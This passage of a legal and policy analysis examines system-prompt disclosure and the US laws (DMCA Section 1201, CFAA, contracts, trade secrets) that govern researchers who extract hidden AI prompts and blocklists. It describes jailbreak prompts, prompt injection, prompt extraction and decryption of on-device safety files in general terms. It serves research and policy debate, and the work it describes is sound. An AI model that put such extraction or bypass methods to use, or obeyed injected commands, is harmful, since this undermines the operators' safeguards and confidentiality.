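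Outsiders can sometimes check that a published passage is in use. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 forbids Claude to draw well-known characters and includes an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the example, Claude refuses to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Claude gave almost exactly the same reply, including the axolotl. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is strong evidence that the passage was in use, at least for his account on that day. Few instructions are this easy to recognise from a reply. A rule to keep answers brief, for instance, would be much harder to detect, because a model might be brief without it.

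### What governments ask for

The US government can ask to see system prompts when it buys AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order lets vendors disclose their system prompts, among other documents, to show that their models are neutral. The Office of Management and Budget, which issues rules for federal agencies, followed with guidance on 11 December 2025.

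OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, resources for users and a way to report outputs that break the two principles. If an agency needs more information for its planned use, it may request the higher level, which covers system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, bias test results, and any prompts or filters that a reseller has added to another company's model.

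The guidance therefore does not oblige any company to disclose a system prompt, and whatever a vendor discloses goes to the agency, not to the public. But OMB does tell agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment and to allow for ending the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies have begun to carry out the guidance, as the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) shows. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

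Neumann and colleagues point out that OMB mentions system prompts under every heading of the higher level except model evaluations. They infer that OMB assumes reading a prompt is enough. This is a little harsh, since an agency can also request bias tests. The more important criticism is that OMB does not tell agencies to check whether a disclosed prompt actually produces neutral answers.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to write a specification for their most advanced models. It covers the principles each model should follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. Evaluators receive the specification, so they can compare it with the model's behaviour. But the Code does not require companies to number the versions of a prompt, log changes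 or repeat an evaluation after an edit. A company that changes its prompt as often as xAI did in July 2025 could leave evaluators with an outdated copy within days.

Few other governments have addressed system prompts. Neumann and colleagues found eight relevant policy documents, some of which deal mainly with security. Among the rest, a British framework tells public-sector teams to document the system prompts they use, and an Australian agency plans to control changes to the prompts used in its trial of AI for assessing procurement bids.

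Neumann and colleagues propose that any rule about a prompt's text should come with tests of the product's behaviour. They also want companies to record and justify each change, account for instructions from every company in the supply chain, and test prompts against clear thresholds before release. Companies would have to do more than publish their prompts, but disclosure would be much more useful because regulators could link a prompt's text to test results.

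Lin and colleagues suggest confidential audits instead. Companies would submit their prompts to independent auditors before launch, and the public would see only whether a product had earned a certificate. This would meet many of the companies' objections to disclosure. But a certificate applies to the text the auditors read, and a company can replace that text in minutes. Auditors would therefore need to review later edits and check that the prompt in use matches the approved one.

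### Disclosure, confidentiality and outside checks

Willison (2025) gave a practical argument for publication, writing that companies that hide system prompts and tool descriptions are hiding "the most useful documentation" from their most sophisticated users. Publication also matters for accountability to all users, because people cannot object to an instruction that slants political answers or encourages them to keep chatting if they don't know it exists. The survey by Neumann, Pi and Singh found wide support for transparency, but it had only 109 participants, so it is a rough guide to public opinion.

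Companies have reasonable arguments for keeping prompts confidential. A published prompt can help people get around safety rules and help attackers plan prompt injection, in which they hide commands in a web page or file that the model will read. Some prompts also contain configuration details or information about user roles. The commercial argument is probably strongest for small companies whose product is largely a carefully written prompt on top of someone else's model, because a rival who had the prompt could quickly copy the product.

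The research that Neumann and colleagues reviewed weakens the security argument for secrecy. It includes defences that reduce leaks, but it also reports consistently high success in extracting prompts across many models. Confidentiality therefore keeps prompts from ordinary users more reliably than from determined attackers. A company could still withhold a few sensitive lines, such as those that would help someone evade a safety rule, and publish the rest with the gaps marked. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they could not have known from xAI's repository.

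Publishing prompts also creates a problem, because a company that expects the public to read its prompt may write it for that audience. It could move a controversial rule into training or a filter, where the public cannot read it, and publish a prompt that states only good intentions. Outside testing is the main protection against this, since the rule would still affect the answers.

Outsiders also notice changes that a company does not announce. Willison's collection of Claude's published prompts checks for new versions once a day. An OpenAI model summarises the differences, because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions. According to the summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic had dropped several rules against fostering dependence, including one against encouraging people to continue a conversation. Breunig noticed the same deletion and suggested that the rules might have either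 made Claude end conversations too abruptly or reduced how much people used it. The prompt cannot show which explanation is right, but because Anthropic publishes both versions, anyone can see what it removed and ask why.

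## Section 1201: the US ban on bypassing access controls

To recover a hidden prompt or blocklist, a researcher may have to get past a barrier the company set up. In the United States, doing so could violate Section 1201 of Title 17, a copyright rule that Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Congress wanted to back up the digital locks that copyright owners use against piracy, but the rule can also apply to a researcher who copies almost nothing and sells nothing. It probably doesn't cover most work on hosted chatbots.

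### What the law forbids

Section 1201 applies only to access controls on works that copyright protects. Computer programs qualify, and a system prompt thousands of words long probably would too. A single banned name would not, because copyright does not cover individual words.

The ban also applies only if a technological measure "effectively controls access" to the work. The statute defines this as a measure that ordinarily requires someone to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. Even a weak password can qualify, because the definition does not depend on how hard the measure is to defeat.

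A researcher violates the ban only if they also circumvent the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Circumventing means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure.

Infringement is not on this list. Fair use, the rule that permits some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism and research, is a defence to infringement and may not excuse bypassing an access control. Tucker Law's *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) warns businesses not to assume that fair use settles the matter. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the bypass must be linked to infringement. The Federal Circuit required a link in a 2004 case about garage door openers, but the Ninth Circuit required none in a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. The Ninth Circuit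 covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools that are designed or marketed mainly for circumvention. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that decrypted DVDs. A researcher who publishes the program used to decrypt a blocklist might be distributing a tool, though publishing the recovered blocklist alone is not.

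A copyright owner who sues can claim either actual losses or between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Someone who bypassed a control 200 times could owe between $40,000 and $500,000 if a court counted each time separately. Circumvention is a crime only when it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so an unpaid hobbyist has more reason to fear a lawsuit than a prosecution. The maximum penalty for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine.

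The permanent exceptions are narrow. One lets a lawful user of a program bypass a control to make another program work with it, and another covers research on encryption itself. The exception for security testing requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer, so it does not cover an outsider who tests a company's servers without asking.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions to the ban on circumvention, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. People who want an exemption must show that the ban is hindering lawful uses of copyrighted works, or is likely to. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024. The exemptions don't lift the ban on distributing circumvention tools, so a researcher who is allowed to bypass an access control may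 still be unable to share the tools for doing it.

### The request for an AI research exemption

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. The Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, took up the idea. They widened it from bias to "trustworthiness", which also covered outputs such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics, including Kevin Klyman, later joined them. Shayne Longpre, whose work on safe harbours the supporters cited, spoke at the April 2024 hearing (transcript, U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

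The opponents were ACT | The App Association, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. No AI developer opposed the proposal under its own name. The disc licensors worried that, because manufacturers were adding AI to players and televisions, an exemption for AI systems might let people break the protection on films. All the opponents thought the proposal was too broad or too early. Joint Creators II and the disc licensors also argued that contracts, not Section 1201, were blocking the research, and this argument proved decisive.

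The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office in April 2024, and Senator Mark Warner wrote in May. The Office summarised both letters in one sentence, as stressing the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. HackerOne (2025) went further, saying the department supported extending the exemptions to researchers who test generative AI for bias. On either description, the letters could do little for the petition, because the Register had to decide whether Section 1201 was hindering the research, and nobody seriously disputed that the research was worthwhile.

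Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, considered the request only for hosted services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, because the supporters' evidence concerned those. She also noticed a flaw in their draft exemption, which covered work on someone else's computer only with the owner's or operator's permission. A researcher who has the company's permission would not need an exemption.

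Perlmutter largely agreed with the supporters on fair use. They argued that researchers study how a program behaves, publish findings that are nothing like the program, and copy little or none of it. She concluded that all four factors courts use to judge fair use would favour the researchers, if their work involved copying that could infringe copyright. The evidence did not make clear which copyrighted programs, if any, a chatbot's user reaches, or whether copyright protects AI models.

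### Accounts, rate limits and safeguards

The supporters pointed to three kinds of barrier, including account logins. Perlmutter accepted that a login is a clear example of an access control and that hacking through one could violate Section 1201. But the supporters described researchers who opened a new account after a ban or borrowed a colleague's. Most federal trial courts have held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the person had no right to use them, because the login system has worked as designed. Perlmutter agreed, but added that she was not approving the conduct.

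Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given period. Unlike an access control, which requires the user to supply something, they require the user to refrain from doing something. As one example of evading a rate limit, the supporters cited slowing down after an error message, as OpenAI's own documentation recommended. Perlmutter reasonably considered this closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.

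Her analysis of safeguards matters most for research on hidden prompts and filters. Filters, system prompts and alignment training do not require a key from the user, and a nearly infinite variety of messages will get an answer. The boundary between allowed and blocked messages is also blurred. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content when nobody was trying to evade them. A jailbreak prompt, which is a message worded to make a model do something its safeguards should prevent, may defeat the purpose of a safeguard. But on the evidence she had, the system processes it like any other message, so she thought it unlikely to count as circumvention.

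Perlmutter also found little evidence that fear of Section 1201 had stopped anyone. After Reid Southen reported that Midjourney produced images resembling copyrighted films, the company banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. The bans were an obstacle, but they came from Midjourney's control of its service, and there was no sign that it had threatened a claim under Section 1201. The supporters also mentioned that OpenAI had accused the New York Times of hacking its products to gather evidence for a lawsuit. Perlmutter replied that the accusation had no clear link to Section 1201.

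The Hacking Policy Council (2024) and the academics had insisted in August that the barriers were "not theoretical". They were right, but this did not answer the objection that removing Section 1201 would leave the barriers in place. Examples of abandoned projects are hard to find because such projects leave few traces. Still, the supporters included many working researchers, and one detailed account of a project dropped on a lawyer's advice about Section 1201 would have helped them a great deal.

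Perlmutter recommended refusal, and the Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

### Signs and locks

A later court ruling on web crawlers, which collect pages automatically, supports Perlmutter's reading of "effectively controls access". Websites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler had ignored these files and so violated Section 1201. Judge Sidney Stein (2025) dismissed that claim on 15 December in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler can ignore the request and reach the page without supplying anything.

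Stein's second reason was that ignoring an instruction isn't circumvention. In his view, a person must disable or void the measure, for example by decrypting a file or hacking into a computer.

Ziff Davis had relied on a 2007 case in which robots.txt counted as an access control. Stein distinguished it because the file in that case actually prevented people from viewing an archived website through the Wayback Machine. Whether a robots.txt file counts as an access control can therefore depend on whether the surrounding software enforces it.

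In an AI product, a system prompt instruction to keep the prompt secret is quite like the sign, since the model may not comply. A filter that blocks every reply containing the prompt is more like the 2007 file, because it keeps the text from the user. But the filter requires no password or other key, so it may not meet the statutory definition. Stein was ruling on the allegations in one complaint, and other courts can disagree. But OpenAI won this ruling by arguing for a narrow reading of Section 1201, and would look inconsistent if it later argued that an instruction to a chatbot is an access control.

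### The disagreement about system prompts

The law requires the Register to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA supported an exemption for AI research. It agreed with the Register that opening new accounts and evading rate limits fall outside Section 1201, but disagreed about system prompts. NTIA argued that if a model is trained not to reveal its system prompt, using a jailbreak prompt to obtain the text is circumvention.

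NTIA has a point about the wording, because "avoid" and "bypass" are broad verbs and the company meant to keep the prompt from users. But a court would also have to find that the model's training effectively controls access, and on that question Perlmutter's view seems stronger. No password or procedure would let an authorised user get the prompt from the chatbot, and the model tends not to reveal it but sometimes does.

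NTIA took this position to help researchers, who need an exemption only if the ban applies to them. But the Librarian refused the exemption, so if a court adopted NTIA's reading, people who extract system prompts would be subject to the ban without an exemption.

### Why the refusal both reassures and exposes researchers

Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) reported the decision as a defeat, while HackerOne titled its account *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "actually good news", because the Office had concluded that common research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. A researcher who receives a threatening letter can now quote several pages of the Office's analysis.

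In one respect this is better than an exemption, which would have come with conditions and expired after three years. Anyone who failed to meet a condition would have looked like a lawbreaker. Perlmutter similarly warned that an unnecessary exemption could imply that everyone outside it was violating the law.

However, the Office does not decide lawsuits. NTIA (2024) had urged it to state plainly when it refuses an exemption because it finds that Section 1201 doesn't apply. NTIA acknowledged that people who relied on such a statement could still face legal challenges, as could people who relied on an exemption. A company can sue under Section 1201 and let the court decide whether it applies, as the medical AI company OpenEvidence did when it sued a competitor. Defending against even a weak claim can cost a student or hobbyist more than they can afford.

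Perlmutter also kept her conclusions tentative and tied them to the evidence, which she repeatedly called thin. Most of the evidence concerned researchers who tried to make chatbots produce harmful content, which differs from recovering a company's hidden text, and she noted that participants had not discussed system prompts at length. Her reasoning about jailbreak prompts seems to apply to both activities, but she rejected NTIA's argument about system prompts in a few lines.

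She was also unsympathetic to unauthorised testing in general, writing that she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for use on other people's servers. She thought the cost of heavy testing might affect a company's ability to offer free or cheap services. A future petition for research on hosted products would have to address that concern, perhaps by limiting how many requests a researcher may send.

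### Encrypted files on a researcher's own device

Her reassurance does not cover files on a phone or laptop. The statute lists decrypting an encrypted work as an example of circumvention, and owning the device makes no difference. Decrypting an AI product's safety files, as someone did with Apple's in 2025, is therefore much closer to a violation than getting a chatbot to reveal its prompt. Copyright may not protect the files if they contain only a short list of words, but encrypted packages often also contain code and longer instructions.

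GitHub Copilot's blocklist, stored as hashes, is harder to classify. Hashing scrambles a word, so working out the original might count as descrambling. But no single word on the list is a copyrighted work, so GitHub would have to argue that its selection of words was original enough to protect. Files that anyone can open, such as the source map that exposed Claude Code, don't raise this problem because they have no access control to bypass.

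The existing exemption for good-faith security research is the most obvious protection for work on a device. It covers computer programs on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on someone else's system with the operator's permission. The sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and researchers must use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Another exemption, for "jailbreaking" phones, is unrelated to jailbreak prompts. It lets owners install or remove apps, so it does not cover reading a hidden blocklist.

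Research on a flaw that lets a malicious program read a user's stored conversations clearly fits the security exemption. Research on political slant fits badly, because a blocklist that suppresses one side's phrases may be working as the company intended, and it can do harm without anyone attacking the product. Research on bias that endangers people falls in between. If a filter recognised threats of suicide in English but not in Spanish, a researcher could plausibly call that a safety failure, but it would be less clear that it was a "security flaw or vulnerability".

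NTIA asked the Office to read the exemption as covering at least some of this work. It suggested that biased or discriminatory output might itself be a flaw whose correction makes a system safer. Perlmutter declined because nobody had petitioned to expand the exemption, she was not sure the evidence would have supported an expansion, and the device and permission conditions would have excluded most of the hosted research anyway. She did not rule out that bias can be a security flaw, but she described the existing and proposed exemptions as covering "distinct uses", which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to rely on NTIA's reading.

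The table applies this reasoning to common kinds of research. The answers are estimates, since courts have decided few cases about AI products.

| What the researcher does | Is it likely to be circumvention? | Would the security-research exemption help? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares a hosted chatbot's answers to ordinary questions | No | Not needed |
| Opens a new account after a ban | No, though it may breach the contract | Not needed |
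| Gets a hosted chatbot to reveal its system prompt | Probably not, in the Register's view; yes, in NTIA's | Not without the operator's permission |
| Hacks through a company's login system | Yes | Not without the operator's permission |
| Reads unencrypted files in an app on their own device | No | Not needed |
| Decrypts files on their own device to find a security flaw | Yes | Probably |
| Decrypts the same files to look for political slant | Yes | Doubtful |

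The law therefore gives the least protection to people who decrypt files on their own devices to study bias or political slant. They meet the exemption's device condition but probably not its purpose condition. A better petition would begin with examples of such research. The 2024 supporters gave none, so Perlmutter had no reason to consider it.

### The 2027 cycle

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026. On 28 October, the Copyright Office issued a notice on the 43 renewal petitions it had received, saying that the Register intends to recommend keeping every existing exemption but one (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exception, which covers repairing medical devices, will go through the full process. The security-research exemption is among those set for renewal (Gayed,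 *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026).

The Office also received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, which it sorted into ten classes along with the disputed medical renewal. Gayed, writing for investors, names six of the classes: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two on video games. None of these is about AI research, though one of the other four could be. The television proposal is similar in spirit to an exemption for AI research, since it would let owners remove software that recognises what they are watching.

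Supporters of each class must file their evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, a new exemption for it through this process would have to wait for the next round, which covers the period after October 2030. HackerOne complained in late 2025 that the government had still not extended any protection to research on AI trustworthiness and accountability.

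According to Gayed, the Office did confirm in the notice that an exemption for text and data mining allows academic researchers at nonprofit institutions to bypass access controls to compile training data for AI models. A university team may therefore, under strict conditions, bypass the access controls on a collection of e-books to train a model, but it has no matching permission to bypass those on a commercial AI product to find out what the product censors.

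Congress could change who makes these decisions. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would make the Register a presidential appointee and transfer several powers from the Library of Congress to the Register, as Joe Mullin reported in Techdirt's *copyright office* archive. Congress could also pass a permanent exemption for AI research, and Perlmutter suggested in 2024 that it might wish to act.

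### Takedown notices against posted prompts and code

Copyright law can also affect researchers after they publish. Under Section 512, another part of the DMCA, a website that hosts users' material can avoid liability for their infringement if it promptly removes material after receiving a proper notice. The sender identifies the work and states a good-faith belief that the posting is unauthorised. No judge reviews the notice first, and the procedure applies even if nobody bypassed an access control. A company could therefore use it against a prompt that its chatbot displayed without being asked, or code that the company published by mistake.

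The procedure works best against complete copies of software. Most of the GitHub copies of Claude Code's source would be hard to defend as fair use, because they reproduced a whole commercial program without comment. An article describing what the code does is much safer, because copyright protects the way a program is written, not the facts about how it works. A company may also have a weaker claim to text its AI wrote, because US copyright protects only human authorship.

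Fair use is less clear for system prompts. Someone who quotes one line to criticise it has a strong fair use argument. Publishing the whole prompt is riskier, though it gives readers the context they need to judge the line. It helps the publisher that prompts are mostly functional, that companies do not usually sell them, and that the purpose is often criticism or research. The fair use argument is weakest when the prompt belongs to a small company whose product is largely that prompt.

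A person who receives a notice can send a counter-notice, and the host must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. But the counter-notice must include the person's name, address and telephone number, and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. Many people who publish extracted prompts use pseudonyms, so some would probably leave the material offline rather than identify themselves. This could also damage later research, because audits like the one by Lin and colleagues depend on public collections that could be removed with a few notices.

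The law does discourage abuse of the procedure. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can owe damages, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) that senders must consider fair use first. Companies that want to hide a prompt also have reason to hesitate, because demanding its removal means claiming the text as their own, which would give readers better evidence that the prompt is genuine than most hobbyists can provide.

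## Computer-misuse law, terms of service and trade secrets in the United States

A researcher who does not violate Section 1201 can still breach a contract, violate computer-misuse law or take a trade secret. Breach of contract is the most common problem, because nearly everyone who tests a hosted chatbot has accepted terms that forbid some of the testing. Computer-misuse and trade-secret claims can carry heavier penalties but are harder for a company to prove. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued rivals over attempts to obtain its system prompt and relied on all three kinds of claim, but the cases ended before any court decided the main questions.

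### What the terms of service forbid

The largest AI companies have similar terms of service and revise them often, so a researcher needs the version in force on the day of a test. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 forbade users to try to discover the underlying components of its services, to extract data automatically, or to bypass its protective measures. A system prompt is arguably an underlying component. If so, a user could breach the contract by trying to discover the prompt's contents, even if the attempt fails.

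Google's May 2024 terms listed jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection as abuse, except within Google's own testing programmes. xAI's 2025 policy forbade users to circumvent safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team (a group that attacks a system to find its faults) or otherwise had xAI's approval. Neither exception helps independent researchers whom the company has not invited.

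Anthropic's consumer terms also banned reverse engineering, but its September 2025 usage policy was narrower on safeguards. It forbade bypassing them without Anthropic's permission to make the model produce harmful output. Someone who got Claude to reveal its tool descriptions, which Anthropic leaves out of its published prompts, could reasonably argue that this output was not harmful, though the ban on reverse engineering might still apply.

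Meta has used similar language even for models that people download. Its policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, forbade users from deliberately circumventing or removing safety measures. When a model runs on someone else's computer, Meta has no account to close, so it would have to enforce the licence in court.

The operator of a hosted service can close a researcher's account much more easily than it can sue. Midjourney, for example, banned Reid Southen's three accounts without having to prove a breach to anyone. A company that bans a researcher loses one customer, but the ban can ruin a study that depends on repeating the same measurement over several months.

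A company that sues for breach of contract has to show that the user accepted the contract, broke it and caused harm. US courts have enforced bans on reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld one in a software licence, although copyright law might have allowed the copying. Harm is often harder to prove. If a hobbyist publishes a prompt and the company loses no customers, it may have little to claim in damages, though it can still ask a judge to order the hobbyist to stop.

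### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. Logging in with a stolen employee password, for example, is access without authorisation. A person exceeds authorised access by entering a system legitimately and then obtaining information in it that they are not entitled to.

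Violations can be crimes, and victims can also sue. A company that sues usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. This loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, so a few days of an outside investigator's time could be enough.

Before 2021, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms could make a visit unauthorised. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academic researchers planned to test recruitment sites for discrimination by creating fictional employers and job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited. Judge John Bates held that breaking those terms would not by itself violate the CFAA. He was concerned that the opposite reading would let private website owners decide what counts as a federal crime.

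The Supreme Court narrowed the statute the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. Department policy forbade this, but he was entitled to use the database for his work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It said the test was whether the gates to that part of the computer are up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

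It is hard to say what would count as an access barrier in a chatbot. A user is entitled to send messages and read the replies, and no separate login protects the system prompt. The company could argue that the prompt is like a file in an off-limits folder, and that it trained the model not to reveal it. That comparison seems weak when the model sometimes reveals the prompt anyway, but it would be stronger if the researcher had broken into an employee's account to read it.

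Public web pages are the easiest case. hiQ Labs collected data from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded that the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" probably does not cover such pages. But later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. AI researchers could likewise have a good defence to a hacking claim but none to a contract claim.

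### Warning letters and the 2022 charging policy

The risk of liability under the CFAA is much higher after a direct warning from the company. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit said that breaking a site's terms is not enough for liability, but it held Power liable because Power kept using Facebook's computers after receiving a letter telling it to stop.

Amazon used this precedent against Perplexity, whose AI agents shop on Amazon for users. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a CFAA violation in March 2026, because Perplexity had continued after a cease-and-desist letter. She ordered Perplexity to stop using the agents on Amazon and to destroy the data they had collected, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

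A later ruling in the case concerned what counts as "access". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) concludes that a design is less likely to cause trouble under the CFAA if the user's own device contacts the website. The firm also stresses that the ruling is narrow and leaves other claims available. The ruling would probably not help someone testing a chatbot, who plainly accesses the company's servers.

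Opening a new account after a ban is therefore riskier under the CFAA than under Section 1201. If the company has also written to the researcher personally to withdraw permission to use the service, a court could treat use of the new account as unauthorised access.

The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk in May 2022 by telling federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy requires researchers to try to avoid harm. Its other conditions closely follow the security exemption to Section 1201, so this part of the policy may not cover someone looking for political slant in a blocklist.

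Another part of the policy gives that person more protection by ruling out charges that rest only on breaking a website's terms. One of its examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites, as the researchers in *Sandvig* had wanted to do. But once someone has received and understood a clear written demand to stop, the department considers any further access unauthorised.

The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. It does not stop states from enforcing their own computer-crime laws or companies from suing. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity under both the CFAA and California's equivalent.

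### When a system prompt is a trade secret

Trade-secret law protects commercially valuable information against people who obtain it dishonestly. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, such information qualifies only if its owner guards it and others cannot readily work it out by proper means.

Some system prompts clearly fail this test. The prompts Anthropic publishes are not secret, and an instruction to be polite has little value to a competitor. The maker of a specialised product has a better case. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, OpenEvidence claimed secrecy for both its prompt and the way its chatbot weighs medical sources and handles repeated questions. A competitor could save a lot of work by copying such methods.

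The instructions that most interest the public often have the least value as trade secrets. The statute protects information whose secrecy has economic value, and a company would struggle to show that for a line like the one that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. xAI had reason to find that line embarrassing, but rivals would have gained nothing by copying it. A whole prompt might still qualify as a trade secret.

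Secrecy is also doubtful if the chatbot gives its prompt to anyone who asks. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether details that a model freely provides can still be a trade secret. The high extraction rates in the research that Neumann and colleagues reviewed support the argument that prompts are easy to obtain. But a prompt that an expert needs many attempts to extract is not obviously "readily" available. Much may depend on how hard the company tried to prevent extraction. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) suggests that stronger defences would reduce leaks and improve a company's claim to protection.

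### Why the method matters

Federal law protects a trade secret only against improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means. A competitor may therefore buy a company's coffee machine and take it apart to learn how it works.

Unlike the buyer of a coffee machine, a chatbot user has no copy to take apart. OpenEvidence compared ordinary testing of its chatbot to tasting a rival's soda, and prompt injection to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. Steptoe, by contrast, describes the defence by likening a chatbot that answers the public to hardware anyone can buy off the shelf. Both comparisons are imperfect, because a person who asks a chatbot for its system prompt does not enter the company's premises but does ask for something the company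 instructed the chatbot to withhold.

According to Chambers, courts might treat such prompting as a breach of duty or as something closer to traditional reverse engineering. The second approach would be better for researchers, but Chambers warns that it could weaken the incentive to develop new products if rivals could copy one another's instructions.

The defence is much harder for someone who used false credentials, such as pretending to be a doctor to open an account, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. A court would still have to decide whether the person obtained the secret through that deception, especially if the same chatbot was open to the public.

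Breaking a contractual ban on reverse engineering is less clearly an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. The ban limits what users may do, which is different from a promise to keep information confidential. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that breaking such a ban did not make reverse engineering trade-secret theft under state law. Courts elsewhere may disagree. Either way, the company could sue for breach of contract.

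Collecting answers at very large scale can also be improper. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website might be misappropriation of trade secrets, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The defendants were competitors who wanted the underlying database. A university that sends a few thousand questions to measure bias is in a much better position, but would be wise to collect only what the study needs.

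Publishing a prompt creates a separate risk, because someone who did not extract it can still be liable for disclosing it if they know that another person obtained it improperly. Federal law gives individuals immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who found instructions to deceive customers in a chatbot's prompt could use this route to alert a regulator. But the immunity does not cover unlawful access to the material or disclosure in a blog post.

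### OpenEvidence against Pathway

OpenEvidence's chatbot answers doctors' questions using medical research. The company's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) says that the public could ask two questions a week, while healthcare professionals had unlimited use of a more powerful version. Professionals registered with their National Provider Identifier (NPI), the ten-digit number the government issues to US healthcare providers.

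On 26 February 2025 OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian rival, and its co-founder Louis Mullie. The complaint alleges that Mullie registered in September 2024 with the number of a real medical professional in Florida, and that on 9 November he sent a series of messages meant to obtain the system prompt. On 19 December OpenEvidence's lawyers demanded that Pathway stop. According to the complaint, Pathway then accessed the service again.

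The lawsuit made claims under trade-secret law, the CFAA, contract law, Section 1201 and a Massachusetts law on unfair competition. OpenEvidence said it had kept the prompt secret by limiting access to a handful of employees, having staff sign confidentiality agreements, and training the model to resist extraction. To meet the CFAA's loss requirement, it said it had spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking the accounts. It asked the court to order the destruction of any Pathway product derived from its secrets, and to let it inspect Pathway's source code and internal messages.

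These demands were large given how little the complaint said about what Pathway had obtained. It alleged "on information and belief" that Pathway had acquired at least some information about the prompt. Lawyers use this phrase for claims they believe but cannot yet prove.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in June, describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot disclosed nothing and repeatedly replied, in varying words, that the question was out of scope. According to the memorandum, Mullie used his own name and email address and, as a Canadian doctor, had no NPI. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's technical lead had opened a Pathway account while posing as a physician.

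On trade secrets, Pathway Medical objected that OpenEvidence had not shown its prompt to the court, even under seal, and had described it mainly with metaphors such as "brain" and "crown jewel". It also argued that trying to obtain a secret is not misappropriation. This second argument is strong against a demand for damages but weaker against a request for an injunction, because the federal statute lets judges prevent threatened as well as actual misappropriation.

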